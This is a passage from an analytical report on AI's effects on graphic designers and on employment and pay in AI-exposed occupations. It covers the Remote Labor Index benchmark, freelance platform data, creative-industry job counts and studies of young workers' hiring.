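| Rights clearance | None | Search for similar logos, list the licences needed |

Designers work out the **brief** mostly through conversation. A bakery owner might say the shop should look "traditional but modern", which rules out very few designs. A good designer finds out that the regulars still use the old name, that the new sign has to be readable from a passing bus, and that the owner's business partner hates brown. An AI agent can interview the owner too, and may ask more questions than a designer in a hurry, but it learns only what the owner thinks to mention. Talking to people is a large part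 of the job, and 95% of designers told O\*NET that they are in contact with others constantly or most of the time.

AI has most visibly changed the concept stage of graphic design. A designer who used to sketch for two days and show the client three ideas can now look through sixty in a morning. Most of them will be useless, because a model trained on existing pictures tends to give a bakery a rolling pin or an ear of wheat, and a logo should keep people from confusing one bakery with another. The work moves from drawing to choosing, which needs taste and some knowledge of what the other bakeries in town look like.

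Making variants of a design takes the most hours and is the easiest step to hand over to AI. An image generator that redraws every bag and banner may change the logo slightly each time, for example by adding a grain to the wheat. An agent that operates ordinary design software avoids this because it can place the same logo file in forty layouts and adjust only the spacing.

Clients may not need a designer for revisions they can explain clearly. Software can follow an instruction such as "Make the blue warmer," but somebody has to work out what is wrong when a client says "It doesn't feel like us."

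Mistakes in **final files** can be expensive, even though preparing them looks like clerical work. A sign maker needs the logo as a vector file, which stores lines and curves, so it stays sharp at any size. Most image generators produce a grid of coloured dots, which blurs when enlarged to three metres. AI agents can convert one into the other, but a bad conversion may go unnoticed until the sign is on the wall.

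No O\*NET task covers **rights clearance**, though the nearest, keeping an archive of images and past work, is rated 78. Somebody still has to check that the font licence covers shop signs and that no other food business has registered a confusingly similar name or mark. AI can search the registers quickly, but judging whether two marks are too similar is a lawyer's job. AI also complicates copyright, because US law protects only work that a person has created. An owner who takes a logo straight from an image generator may not be able to use copyright to stop a rival from copying it, although trademark law can still protect the logo once the bakery trades under it. According to *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano 2026), media companies say little about their use of AI, partly for fear of weakening their copyrights.

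This gives a large company a reason to keep a designer involved, but a market trader printing one banner is unlikely to care. Legal responsibility in general protects designers much less than it protects electricians. In O\*NET's survey, 47 percent of designers said an uncorrectable mistake in their work would be "not serious at all".

### Testing AI on whole projects

AI may be able to do most of the steps in a job without being able to deliver the finished job. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether it can deliver finished jobs in design and many other kinds of remote work. They are mostly researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers.

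The researchers bought finished projects from experienced freelancers, along with the client's brief and any accompanying files, and added some examples from elsewhere. They ended up with 240 projects in 23 categories, including design, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. An AI agent received the same brief and files. Three people then compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would have accepted it as the commissioned work.

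Manus, the best agent at publication, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5 percent. Those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so they were cheaper than average. Evaluators marked 46 percent of all the AI work as poor quality and 36 percent as incomplete, and 18 percent had corrupted files. Common failures included videos that lasted eight seconds instead of the requested eight minutes and houses whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

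Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed 94 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. Two people who each accepted 3 percent of the projects at random would agree about as often, because they would both reject nearly everything. The researchers did re-check every piece of AI work that the evaluators had accepted, so the successes are probably real.

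The successes were mostly creative work, and included advertisements, logos, sound effects, reports and interactive charts. The 2.5 percent average is therefore a poor guide to how well AI makes logos and small advertisements, which were among the things it already did best.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the top score to 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. The best result before these three was 4.2 percent. Newer models have come out since, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current agents would probably score higher.

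Better models explain only part of the rise. The testers also gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 a project, while the median project had cost $200 when a person did it. At that price, a client who has to check the results and will reject five out of six saves nothing. That changes quickly if the success rate keeps rising or the models become cheaper to run.

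Checking the work is also hard. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a malformed block. The testers built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators, and it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.3 percent. For now, someone who can open the files and knows what they should contain has to check them. This favors designers, whose second most important O\*NET task is reviewing final layouts.

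The AI agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer, so a 40-hour rebranding isn't safer than a two-hour poster just because it takes longer. The steps a project contains matter more, and the index leaves out many of them. Mazeika and colleagues excluded any work that involved dealing with the client, so the brief was always complete and nobody ever asked for changes. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes the same objection to this and similar tests, arguing that the projects are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could take over a whole profession.

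Epoch AI, which published Brand and Burnham's report, has also tested AI models in conditions closer to a real workplace. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design, and marked the work as a colleague's would be marked. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average across all the tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and none reached the standard expected of an employee.

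The 65 percent is much higher than the 15.8 percent partly because it includes credit for incomplete work, while the index counts only finished work. Both kinds of score matter to designers. The bakery's owner needs a finished logo, but a designer can complete an unfinished layout in an hour.

### What happened on the freelance platforms

If AI were replacing designers, freelancers would probably lose work first, because clients can stop hiring them without having to dismiss anyone. Freelancing on online platforms such as Upwork is also unusually easy to study, because the platforms record every advert and contract.

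Demirci, Hannane and Zhu estimated that adverts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17 percent after image generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E came out, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Adverts for writing, software and similar work fell by 21 percent after ChatGPT's release. The estimates come from difference-in-differences, a method that here compares the change in adverts for exposed work with the change in adverts for work that AI could do less of, such as data entry and audio and video services. If design adverts fell by 12 percent while the comparison adverts rose by 6 percent, for example, the estimated fall would be about 17 percent, because design adverts would be that far below the level they would have reached by growing at the same rate as the comparison group.

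The method assumes that AI does not affect the comparison group. That assumption was reasonable in 2023, but data entry is now among the jobs most exposed to AI, so a study that used the same comparison today would probably underestimate the damage to design.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied freelancers rather than adverts. In a summary for Brookings, they report that people in the more exposed occupations had about 2 percent fewer contracts and earned about 5 percent less after the new tools appeared. Both declines are much smaller than the 17 percent fall in adverts. Part of the reason may be that many adverts never lead to a hire, so adverts can fall more than paid work does. The experienced freelancers who charged the most did worse than the others.

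By contrast, in a cruder analysis reported by Entrepreneur in early 2024, freelance adverts for graphic design had increased since ChatGPT's release, and those for video editing were up by 39 percent. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether design adverts would have grown faster without AI. Its author suggested that AI tools were good enough to replace some writing but not yet images and video, which was fair at the time.

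Later evidence mostly suggests that clients have become less willing to pay for skill that AI can imitate. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied 49,610 Upwork freelancers and almost 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7 percent in the categories exposed to language models. In those categories, a freelancer's profile, education, work history and client ratings became about 7.8 percent less predictive of who got hired, while the hourly rate became more predictive. An excellent track record still helps, but clients give it less weight. Because the study sorts jobs by their exposure to language models, it may have counted some design work as less exposed to AI than it is.

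According to a study described by the Oxford Internet Institute, demand shifts away from expert freelancers where AI can substitute for a skill, but may shift towards them where AI complements it. This would explain why Hui and colleagues found that established freelancers suffered more. A client who needs one adequate poster no longer has to pay extra for a reliable designer.

Beginners have lost work in a different way, because there are fewer of the small jobs they relied on. Upwork's management told investors in early 2026 that AI was clearly hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the platforms' figures. Most projects in the Remote Labor Index, which have a median price of $200, would fall into that band. Huxiu also reports that entry-level projects fell from nearly 15 percent of Upwork's total in 2024 to under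 9 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the number of entry-level projects fell by another 29.3 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for all projects. These figures cover all kinds of freelance work, not just design.

Some of the lost work has come back in a new form. In the first quarter of 2026, Upwork had 90 percent more contracts for generative AI and creative production than a year earlier, though average earnings per contract were 13 percent lower, which works out to roughly 65 percent more money in total. A new category of work can grow this quickly for reasons other than cheaper design bringing in far more customers, such as clients moving jobs into it from older categories.

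AI-related freelance projects pay more mainly because they are bigger, while hourly rates are about the same. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork published on 10 November 2026, reports larger budgets for these projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher than for other adverts in the same line of work and month, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher. Hourly contracts ran to about 41 percent more hours in their first 90 days.

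Ramp, a company that handles business spending, studied its customers' expenses, and New Bearings, a site that collects forecasts for individual occupations, summarises the results. More than half of the businesses that paid freelance platforms in 2022 had stopped completely by 2025, and graphic design was among the categories that lost most. The platforms' share of company spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share spent on AI models rose from zero to 2.85 percent. Ramp calculates that firms spent three cents on AI for every dollar they saved on freelancers.

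Ramp's figures are consistent with AI replacing many small design jobs, but they can't establish how many. A firm that bought a logo in 2022 would not normally buy another in 2025, so many customers would have stopped hiring freelancers even without AI. The share spent on AI also rose by more than five times as much as the share spent on freelancers fell, so most of the AI spending bought something other than a substitute for freelancers.

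### Counting designers in 2026

Outside the platforms, reports from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether creative jobs are vanishing or growing, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politano | Jobs in US creative and media industries | Down more than 200,000 in four years |
| Otis College | Jobs in California's creative economy | Down about 114,000 since late 2022 |
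| Adobe | Job adverts for US creative professionals | Up 8%, September 2025 to April 2026 |
| Bristol Creative Industries | Jobs in the UK's creative industries, 2024 | Employees down 31,000, self-employed up 21,000 |
| Gallup | Hours worked by US artists, including freelancers | Higher from 2022 to 2024 |
| OpenAI | Nobody (a model's estimate of future demand) | Growth |
| BLS | Graphic designers in all industries | Up 2%, 2024 to 2034 |

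The loss of 200,000 jobs became widely known through the Futurism article *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026). The article relies on an analysis by Politano, which uses BLS employment figures for whole industries. These figures include an accountant at a film studio but not a designer at a supermarket chain.

Nearly half of the 200,000 lost jobs were in film and sound recording, and more than 70,000 were in publishing, where newspapers and magazines had been cutting staff for decades. Politano identifies graphic design as a sector in an unusual downturn, but design firms account for only part of the remaining 30,000 or so losses, which also include broadcasting and streaming.

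Politano is also more careful about the cause than the Futurism headline, and says it is extremely difficult to prove how many jobs AI has eliminated. The best evidence for AI's role in the analysis is that every digital part of the arts is losing jobs while live entertainment is growing, but other changes would also produce this pattern. Axios (2026) attributes the film losses to the end of the streaming boom, company mergers and production moving out of the United States, none of which would affect concert halls.

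Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) states that California's creative economy is shrinking "but not because of AI". Film, television and sound lost 29.6 percent of their jobs, and traditional media lost 33.8 percent. The report's explanation is plausible for Hollywood, but it doesn't show that AI has spared designers, because their losses would barely change totals dominated by film.

The main evidence of growth comes from Adobe, which sells the software most designers use. Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* reports that adverts for creative professionals rose by 8 percent between September 2025 and April 2026. Adverts can increase without more jobs, though, partly because an employer may advertise the same post several times. Seven months is also too short to distinguish a trend from normal seasonal hiring. Adobe says that about 12 million Americans are training to move into creative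 work of some kind. Even if the true number were a tenth of that, it would far exceed the 20,000 openings a year that BLS expects for graphic designers.

Self-employment explains some of the remaining conflict in the evidence, because many designers work for themselves and are left out of counts of employees. *Creative industries sees drop in employee jobs and rise in self-employed roles* (2025), Bristol Creative Industries' summary of official UK figures, reports that employee jobs fell in 2024 while self-employed roles rose, and that the total fell by 10,000. Because employee counts miss the self-employed, Gallup prefers US census data. Those data show that artists in the more exposed occupations worked more hours in total from 2022 to 2024. Their earnings rose slightly in 2023 but lost part of that gain the next year, so the longer hours don't show that they were better off. The group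 includes painters and musicians as well as designers, and the data end before AI agents became common.

OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) is optimistic about graphic designers because a language model rated demand for design as highly elastic. This is believable, since a bakery that could never afford a designer may now want menus, posters and a video for every new loaf. But the owner can also make those without hiring anybody, in which case the amount of design increases without any increase in the number of designers.

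O\*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends* reports a BLS projection that the number of graphic designers, including the self-employed, would rise 2 percent, from 265,900 in 2024 to 271,500 in 2034. That is about 560 more jobs a year, so almost all of the 20,000 yearly openings would come from people leaving the occupation. In the newer BLS projections for 2025 to 2035, the wider arts and media group grows less than half as fast as all occupations. Even this slow growth assumes that technology advances at an ordinary pace, and image generation has already advanced faster.

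None of the counts in the table tracks graphic designers specifically through 2026. The most reasonable reading is that the number of designers has not collapsed, but staff jobs in media and design firms have become scarcer and more of the remaining work is freelance. Citing the 200,000 figure as the number of designers AI has replaced is wrong by a wide margin.

### Who gains and who loses

AI affects senior and junior designers differently, which totals for the occupation don't show. In a hypothetical breakdown of the bakery's rebranding, a senior designer used to spend 18 hours, mostly on the brief, the concepts and the rights, and a junior spent 22 hours, mostly on variants and files. AI saves the senior designer three of those hours and the junior 16.

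| | Hours per project before AI | Hours with AI | Projects needed to fill the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior designer | 18 | 15 | 1.2 times as many |
| Junior designer | 22 | 6 | 3.7 times as many |

If lower prices doubled the number of projects, the studio would need two thirds more senior time but only a little over half the junior time it uses now. Demand for design could therefore be as elastic as OpenAI's model assumes, and total employment could hold up, while junior jobs, the usual way into the profession, became scarcer. The fall in entry-level projects on Upwork is consistent with this, though a general slump in small contracts would look much the same.

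The split fits Autor and Thompson's argument about expertise. Laying out dozens of similar banners is a chore for an art director, who sets a project's overall look, so automating it leaves the art director with the work that few people can do. But production artists, who prepare other people's designs for print and screen, are paid for their skill at those layouts.

Pay data don't yet show art directors gaining. Adobe compared BLS pay figures for 2015 and 2025 after allowing for inflation.

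| Occupation | Median pay, 2025 | Change since 2015 after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Art directors | $114,850 | −5.8% |
| Graphic designers | $62,960 | −1.2% |
| Desktop publishers | $55,290 | +2.2% |
| Web and digital interface designers | $104,000 | +17.8% |

Art directors did worse than the designers they supervise, and desktop publishers, who do some of the most routine layout work, did slightly better than either. Image generators existed for only the last three of these ten years, so the figures are a weak test of their effect, but they are evidence against the idea that seniority alone brings higher pay. People who design how websites and apps work, which involves testing a product with its users and working alongside programmers, did best by a clear margin. It is uncertain whether their advantage will last, given how much of the programming AI now does.

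Designers' exposure to AI depends as much on the type of client as on seniority. Cheap one-off jobs are the most at risk because the client loses little if the result is mediocre. Designers told Adobe that adequate but unremarkable AI work is taking over smaller projects such as social media posts, and that clients now expect pitches in days instead of weeks. Shop owners who can make a poster in five minutes benefit, as do shoppers who can read the opening hours on it.

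Graphic designers are better protected from AI when they are responsible for mistakes. A food company that changes the packaging on 300 products has to get every allergen panel right, keep the colours consistent across several printers, and be sure it owns the artwork. A mistake means destroying stock, so the company is paying partly for the designer's judgement and partly for someone to call when a delivery arrives in the wrong colour. AI can do much of the layout without ending that relationship, though the company may want a team of four instead of ten.

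Senior designers learned their judgement largely by doing the production work that AI is now taking over. Resizing logos, for example, teaches a junior which ones still work at different sizes. Studios that stop hiring juniors save money immediately but run short of experienced designers some years later, and no single studio has much reason to train designers whom its competitors can then hire. If studios still hire them, juniors might instead learn, perhaps faster, by directing AI and showing the results to clients from their first month.

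## What has happened to employment and pay in exposed occupations

American employers have not cut large numbers of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. But since late 2022 they have hired fewer young people in those occupations, just as clients on freelance platforms seem to have cut back on junior design work. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI, because interest rates rose and technology companies ended a hiring spree at about the same time.

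### Young workers in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between late 2022 and September 2025, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software developers and customer service representatives, fell by 6 percent, while the number of older workers in those occupations rose by 6 to 9 percent. In the less exposed occupations, young workers did about as well as older ones.

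The study's widely quoted figure, a 16 percent relative fall in employment, comes from comparing workers within the same firm. Suppose a bank has a bad year and cuts its young security guards by 10 percent and its young analysts by 25 percent. The comparison removes the 10 percent fall shared by both groups, which leaves a relative fall of about 17 percent for the analysts. Experienced workers showed no significant fall on this measure.

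Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Claude's usage records to separate occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks from those where they mostly use it to help them work. Employment of young workers fell in the occupations with mostly automated use and grew in those where AI was used most to help workers. This is the study's most direct test of whether AI replaces or complements workers, though it relies on usage data from one company's chatbot.

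In August 2026, the same economists updated their figures in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They report that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. This left a gap of 19 percent between the exposed occupations and the rest, relative to their starting levels (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap isn't comparable with the earlier figure of 16 percent, which compares workers within firms. Calculated the same way as the 19 percent, it was 15 percent in July 2025.

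In the update, the gap shrinks when the economists account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring still point in the same direction, but they now depend more on the details of the method, so the 16 percent figure is less certain than it first seemed.

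The new version adds a possible explanation. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, the kind taught in textbooks and written procedures, but has risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. A junior accountant who knows the rules now competes with software that can also apply them, while a senior accountant who can tell that a client's figures look odd has a skill that few people have written down.

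This seems to conflict with workplace experiments, in which AI often helps beginners most. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a call centre where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent overall and by 30 percent among less skilled agents, but didn't raise it among the best. An employer might hire more beginners because each is more useful. It could also handle the same number of calls with about 23 percent fewer of them, and customers don't phone a helpline more often just because each call is cheaper to answer.

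### Studies of all workers

Among workers of all ages taken together, exposure to AI is not clearly linked to job loss. SIEPR, which ranks occupations by the ability-based scores of Felten and colleagues, calculates that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Massenkoff and McCrory, who built the observed exposure measure, also found that unemployment rose no faster among the most exposed workers.

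The Yale Budget Lab compares how quickly the mix of occupations is changing now with how quickly it changed after computers and the internet arrived. In October 2025, it found no discernible disruption 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). The mix was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but the change had started before employers were using much AI. The Lab also found that exposure, automation and augmentation showed no link to employment or unemployment, according to its key findings in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that AI has so far changed the content of jobs more than their number.

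A measure of the whole labour market could easily miss the change in the payroll records. If 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations made up 3 percent of all workers, a 19 percent shortfall among them would be less than 0.6 percent of total employment. Yale's result therefore doesn't contradict the payroll study, but it rules out the much larger upheaval some executives have predicted.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard combined data on workers' AI adoption with data on their employers. According to SIEPR, AI changed workers' tasks and how they spent their time, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings. In more recent work, they observe that early-career employment has fallen in Denmark too, but that firms adopting AI have mostly reorganised tasks without cutting staff. This counts against AI as the cause, since the losses ought to be largest in the firms that use it. Lund and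 colleagues explain that the study covers only some occupations because its researchers had to match American exposure scores to an international list of jobs.

American firms mostly report small effects as well. SIEPR cites Census data in which only 5 percent of firms say AI has affected their employment, with as many gains as losses. It also cites a study by Ramp, the business-spending company, in which employment at firms that bought AI grew by 10 percent over the next two years. Growing companies are probably more likely to buy new software, so the study doesn't establish that AI creates jobs.

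Dominski and Lee (2025) found much larger losses. They scored occupations' exposure to successive generations of AI, up to agents, and combined the scores with the US government's monthly household survey to compare late 2022 and early 2023 with the same months two years later. Lund and colleagues report that a 10-point increase in exposure was associated with a 5.6 to 8.5 percentage point fall in employment. At that rate, employment in an occupation 30 points more exposed than another would have fallen 17 to 26 percentage points further in two years. A gap that large among workers of all ages should be visible in the payroll records and Yale's tracker. The size of the estimate is therefore hard to believe, though its direction may be right.

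The Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) found the opposite. It used the same household survey to compare 2017–19 with January 2023 to June 2026, leaving out the pandemic years. Employment fell by an estimated 2.6 percent in occupations with an exposure score of 0 and grew by 9.3 percent in those with a score of 3.5. Nearly all of the growth went to men, whose employment in the more exposed occupations rose by 17.8 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for women. Workers without a bachelor's degree account for much of that difference.

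### Graduates and junior staff

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares young people by what they studied. It finds that initial employment among the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings fell by 13 percent. Part of the loss in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

Yet unemployment among recent graduates as a whole did not jump in 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared June, July and August with the same months in earlier years, and compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' relative unemployment. They still found none when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking, which adds nearly two percentage points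 to the unemployment rate.

These two results can both be correct. A computer science graduate who works in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures but as a loss of earnings in the Census Bureau's. Fairlie and Wu also study all recent graduates, so nurses and teachers would dilute a loss among those with the most exposed degrees. Their result is still evidence against the more dramatic forecasts, such as the warning by the head of the investment company BlackRock that graduates might face their highest unemployment in years, even without a recession.

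*Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, tests whether the fall in junior employment is unique to the United States. It uses online résumés and related data for large firms there and in the European Union. After 2022, early-career employment shrank in both regions, with larger declines in more exposed groups. Once the researchers adjusted for shocks to individual firms, the declines were similar in size in the two regions.

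The exposure score is unusual because it measures the tone of news coverage about AI and particular tasks. This keeps it up to date, but if journalists write gloomily about jobs that are already shrinking, the score partly measures the decline it is supposed to explain. Central banks in Europe also raised interest rates in 2022, so the similarity between the regions can't separate the effect of AI from that of higher borrowing costs.

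Evidence from other countries is mixed. Bagnoli and colleagues cite a British study in which firms cut junior positions mainly by hiring less. They also cite a Finnish study that found no distinguishable difference in jobs or wages between more and less exposed occupations in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

### White-collar and blue-collar jobs since 2023

The largest claimed effect is a shortage of 1.5 million white-collar jobs in the United States. It comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study and campaign on jobs. The researchers extended the growth of white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 up to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual number of about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

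White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 or so of the roughly 1.5 million missing jobs are ones that would have been added if growth had continued, so the size of the gap depends on the trend line. The gap is 4.5 percent of projected employment, and growth about two thirds of a percentage point a year slower than before 2019 would produce all of it, whatever the cause. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as possible contributors.

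The fall of 700,000 jobs doesn't depend on the trend line, and the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs over the same period. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) reports that finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, which together produce more than 40 percent of American GDP, have lost jobs since late 2022 while their output has kept growing. AI could have caused this, but so could companies finding that they had hired too many people in 2021.

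Those figures cover industries rather than occupations, so they have the same flaw as the counts of creative-industry jobs. No source here gives a clean count of blue-collar employment to compare with the white-collar figure. The 4.4 million new jobs include home carers and nurses as well as electricians. The table shows the closest available comparisons.

| Measure | White-collar or highly exposed | Other or less exposed |
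|---|---|---|
| Jobs since April 2023 | −0.7 million | +4.4 million |
| Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| Rise in unemployment rate since 2022 | +0.77 points | +0.85 points |

Office workers have fared worse than manual workers in employment but not in unemployment. This can happen because people whom companies never hired for office jobs don't count as unemployed office workers. Some find other work, and graduates who have never had a job are left out of the figures. Manual workers can also face higher unemployment during a general slowdown even while the number of jobs like theirs grows. OpenAI's four groups of jobs showed a similar pattern.

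Revelio Labs (2025), which tracks employment through more than 100 million US profiles, reported in November that white-collar jobs were holding up fairly well while blue-collar work was "taking the brunt of the slowdown". A single month's release is weaker evidence than a three-year count, but construction and manufacturing had been losing work for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

### Why the studies disagree

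The main studies differ in the period they compare, the exposure score they use and the outcome they measure.

| Study | Period compared | Exposure score | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | November 2022 to June 2026 | 2023 task ratings | Young workers in exposed jobs 19% behind |
| SIEPR | 2022 to 2026 | Abilities | Unemployment up no more in exposed jobs |
| Dominski and Lee | Winter 2022–23 to winter 2024–25 | Abilities of successive AI models | Lower employment in exposed jobs |
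| Bagnoli and colleagues | October 2022 to October 2025 | Tone of news coverage | Junior jobs down more in exposed groups |
| Smith | 2017–19 to 2023–26 | O\*NET-based score | Employment up more in exposed jobs |

**The start date** alone can reverse a result. Suppose an exposed occupation had 100,000 workers in 2018, 115,000 in November 2022 after a hiring boom, and 109,000 in mid-2026. A study that starts in 2018 would find 9 percent growth, and one that starts in November 2022 would find a 5 percent loss. Pew's method resembles the first, and the payroll study's resembles the second. Neither is wrong, but researchers who use the later start will attribute the end of a boom to AI unless they also check employment before the boom.

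Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by November 2022, exposed young workers had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers, so the fall since then has taken them below it. This answers much of the objection about overhiring, at least for young workers.

**Interest rates** are a more serious rival explanation. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. SIEPR cites two papers that found that hiring in exposed occupations was falling after the rate rises started but before ChatGPT's release. According to Fortune (2026), Google economists blamed interest rates for the losses among young workers, while other critics pointed to overhiring in technology and the effects of remote work.

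Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, published in February, that interest rates affect employment in general but don't seem to explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Their August update adds that the gap kept widening well after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms or control for exposure to rate rises and remote work. SIEPR points out, though, that with some of these controls the losses don't become notable until 2024. AI is therefore a poor explanation for the changes in 2022 and 2023, when few companies were making serious use of chatbots, but a much better one for the changes since.

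A long decline in the advantage of a degree may also contribute to the gap. Young graduates used to find work faster than people with only a high school education, but this began to change after 2000, according to research by Barış Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reported in Business Journal Daily. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so the decline could look like an effect of AI. However, the payroll study found the same gap in occupations that employ few graduates, which limits how much the decline can explain.

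**Hiring slowdowns** escape studies that look for layoffs. If separations and hiring are steady, the unemployment rate settles at:

*unemployment rate* = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

Here *s* is the share of employed people who leave or lose their jobs each month, and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find one. With *s* at 1.5 percent and *f* at 36 percent, unemployment is 4 percent. If *f* drops to 30 percent, unemployment rises to 4.8 percent with no increase in layoffs.

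Exposed workers seem to be losing ground because they take longer to find new jobs. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) finds that slower job-finding, rather than faster job loss, explains why unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond also find a larger fall in job-finding among exposed workers in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*. Their companion article, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), estimates that less exposed workers account for about half of the overall fall since mid-2023, so much of the slowdown must have causes other than AI.

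Layoff announcements are a poor guide for the same reason. Companies increasingly blame AI for job cuts, but economists and industry leaders are sceptical, according to SIEPR, because some firms are freeing up cash to invest in AI or undoing earlier overhiring. Personnel managers say the effects are clearer in merged roles and in posts that companies don't fill. In the Federal Reserve's regional reports, a Boston-area staffing firm said that AI had played no part in its clients' layoffs, while an IT services company had paused hiring as it considered using AI instead, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

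**The choice of exposure score** has only a limited effect on the findings. The Economic Innovation Group got similar results with five measures, and the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found remained when they used other measures. But the choice is one likely reason why Kaymak finds a larger rise in unemployment in exposed occupations and SIEPR doesn't. Kaymak ranks occupations by their tasks, and SIEPR ranks them by the abilities they require.

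A relative decline in employment is easily mistaken for an absolute one. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from the first group to the second. The groups now number 90 and 110, a relative gap of 18 percent, though everyone still has a job. The real figures are similar, with employment down 11 percent in exposed jobs and up 10 percent in others. Some of the resulting 19 percent gap probably reflects young people working in different jobs, as the Census Bureau's graduates did, so the share without work because of AI must be well below a fifth.

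### Findings that hold up

The fall in hiring of young people into exposed occupations holds up best against these objections. It appears in payroll records, American and European résumé data, and British data. Tucker (2026) found broadly similar patterns by age and industry in US government employment records. The finding that reduced hiring accounts for most of the fall in young people's employment in these occupations is nearly as well supported, because it comes from several separate sources. No study here shows widespread job losses across the economy, and the researchers who raised the alarm about young workers agree.

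The share of the fall caused by AI is much less certain. Interest rates and overhiring can explain part of the early decline, but they don't easily explain a gap that was still widening in mid-2026. Interest rates also don't explain why losses would be larger where people use AI to automate tasks. The best reason for doubt is the Danish finding that employment didn't fall more in firms that adopted AI. AI probably accounts for a substantial part of the widening since 2024, but the figure of 1.5 million missing office jobs doesn't measure its effect.

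### Pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in salary trends by age or exposure to AI, even where employment of young workers had fallen. They suggest that pay may be slow to adjust, since employers find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut someone's salary. Their data cover only base pay, so they would miss cuts to bonuses.

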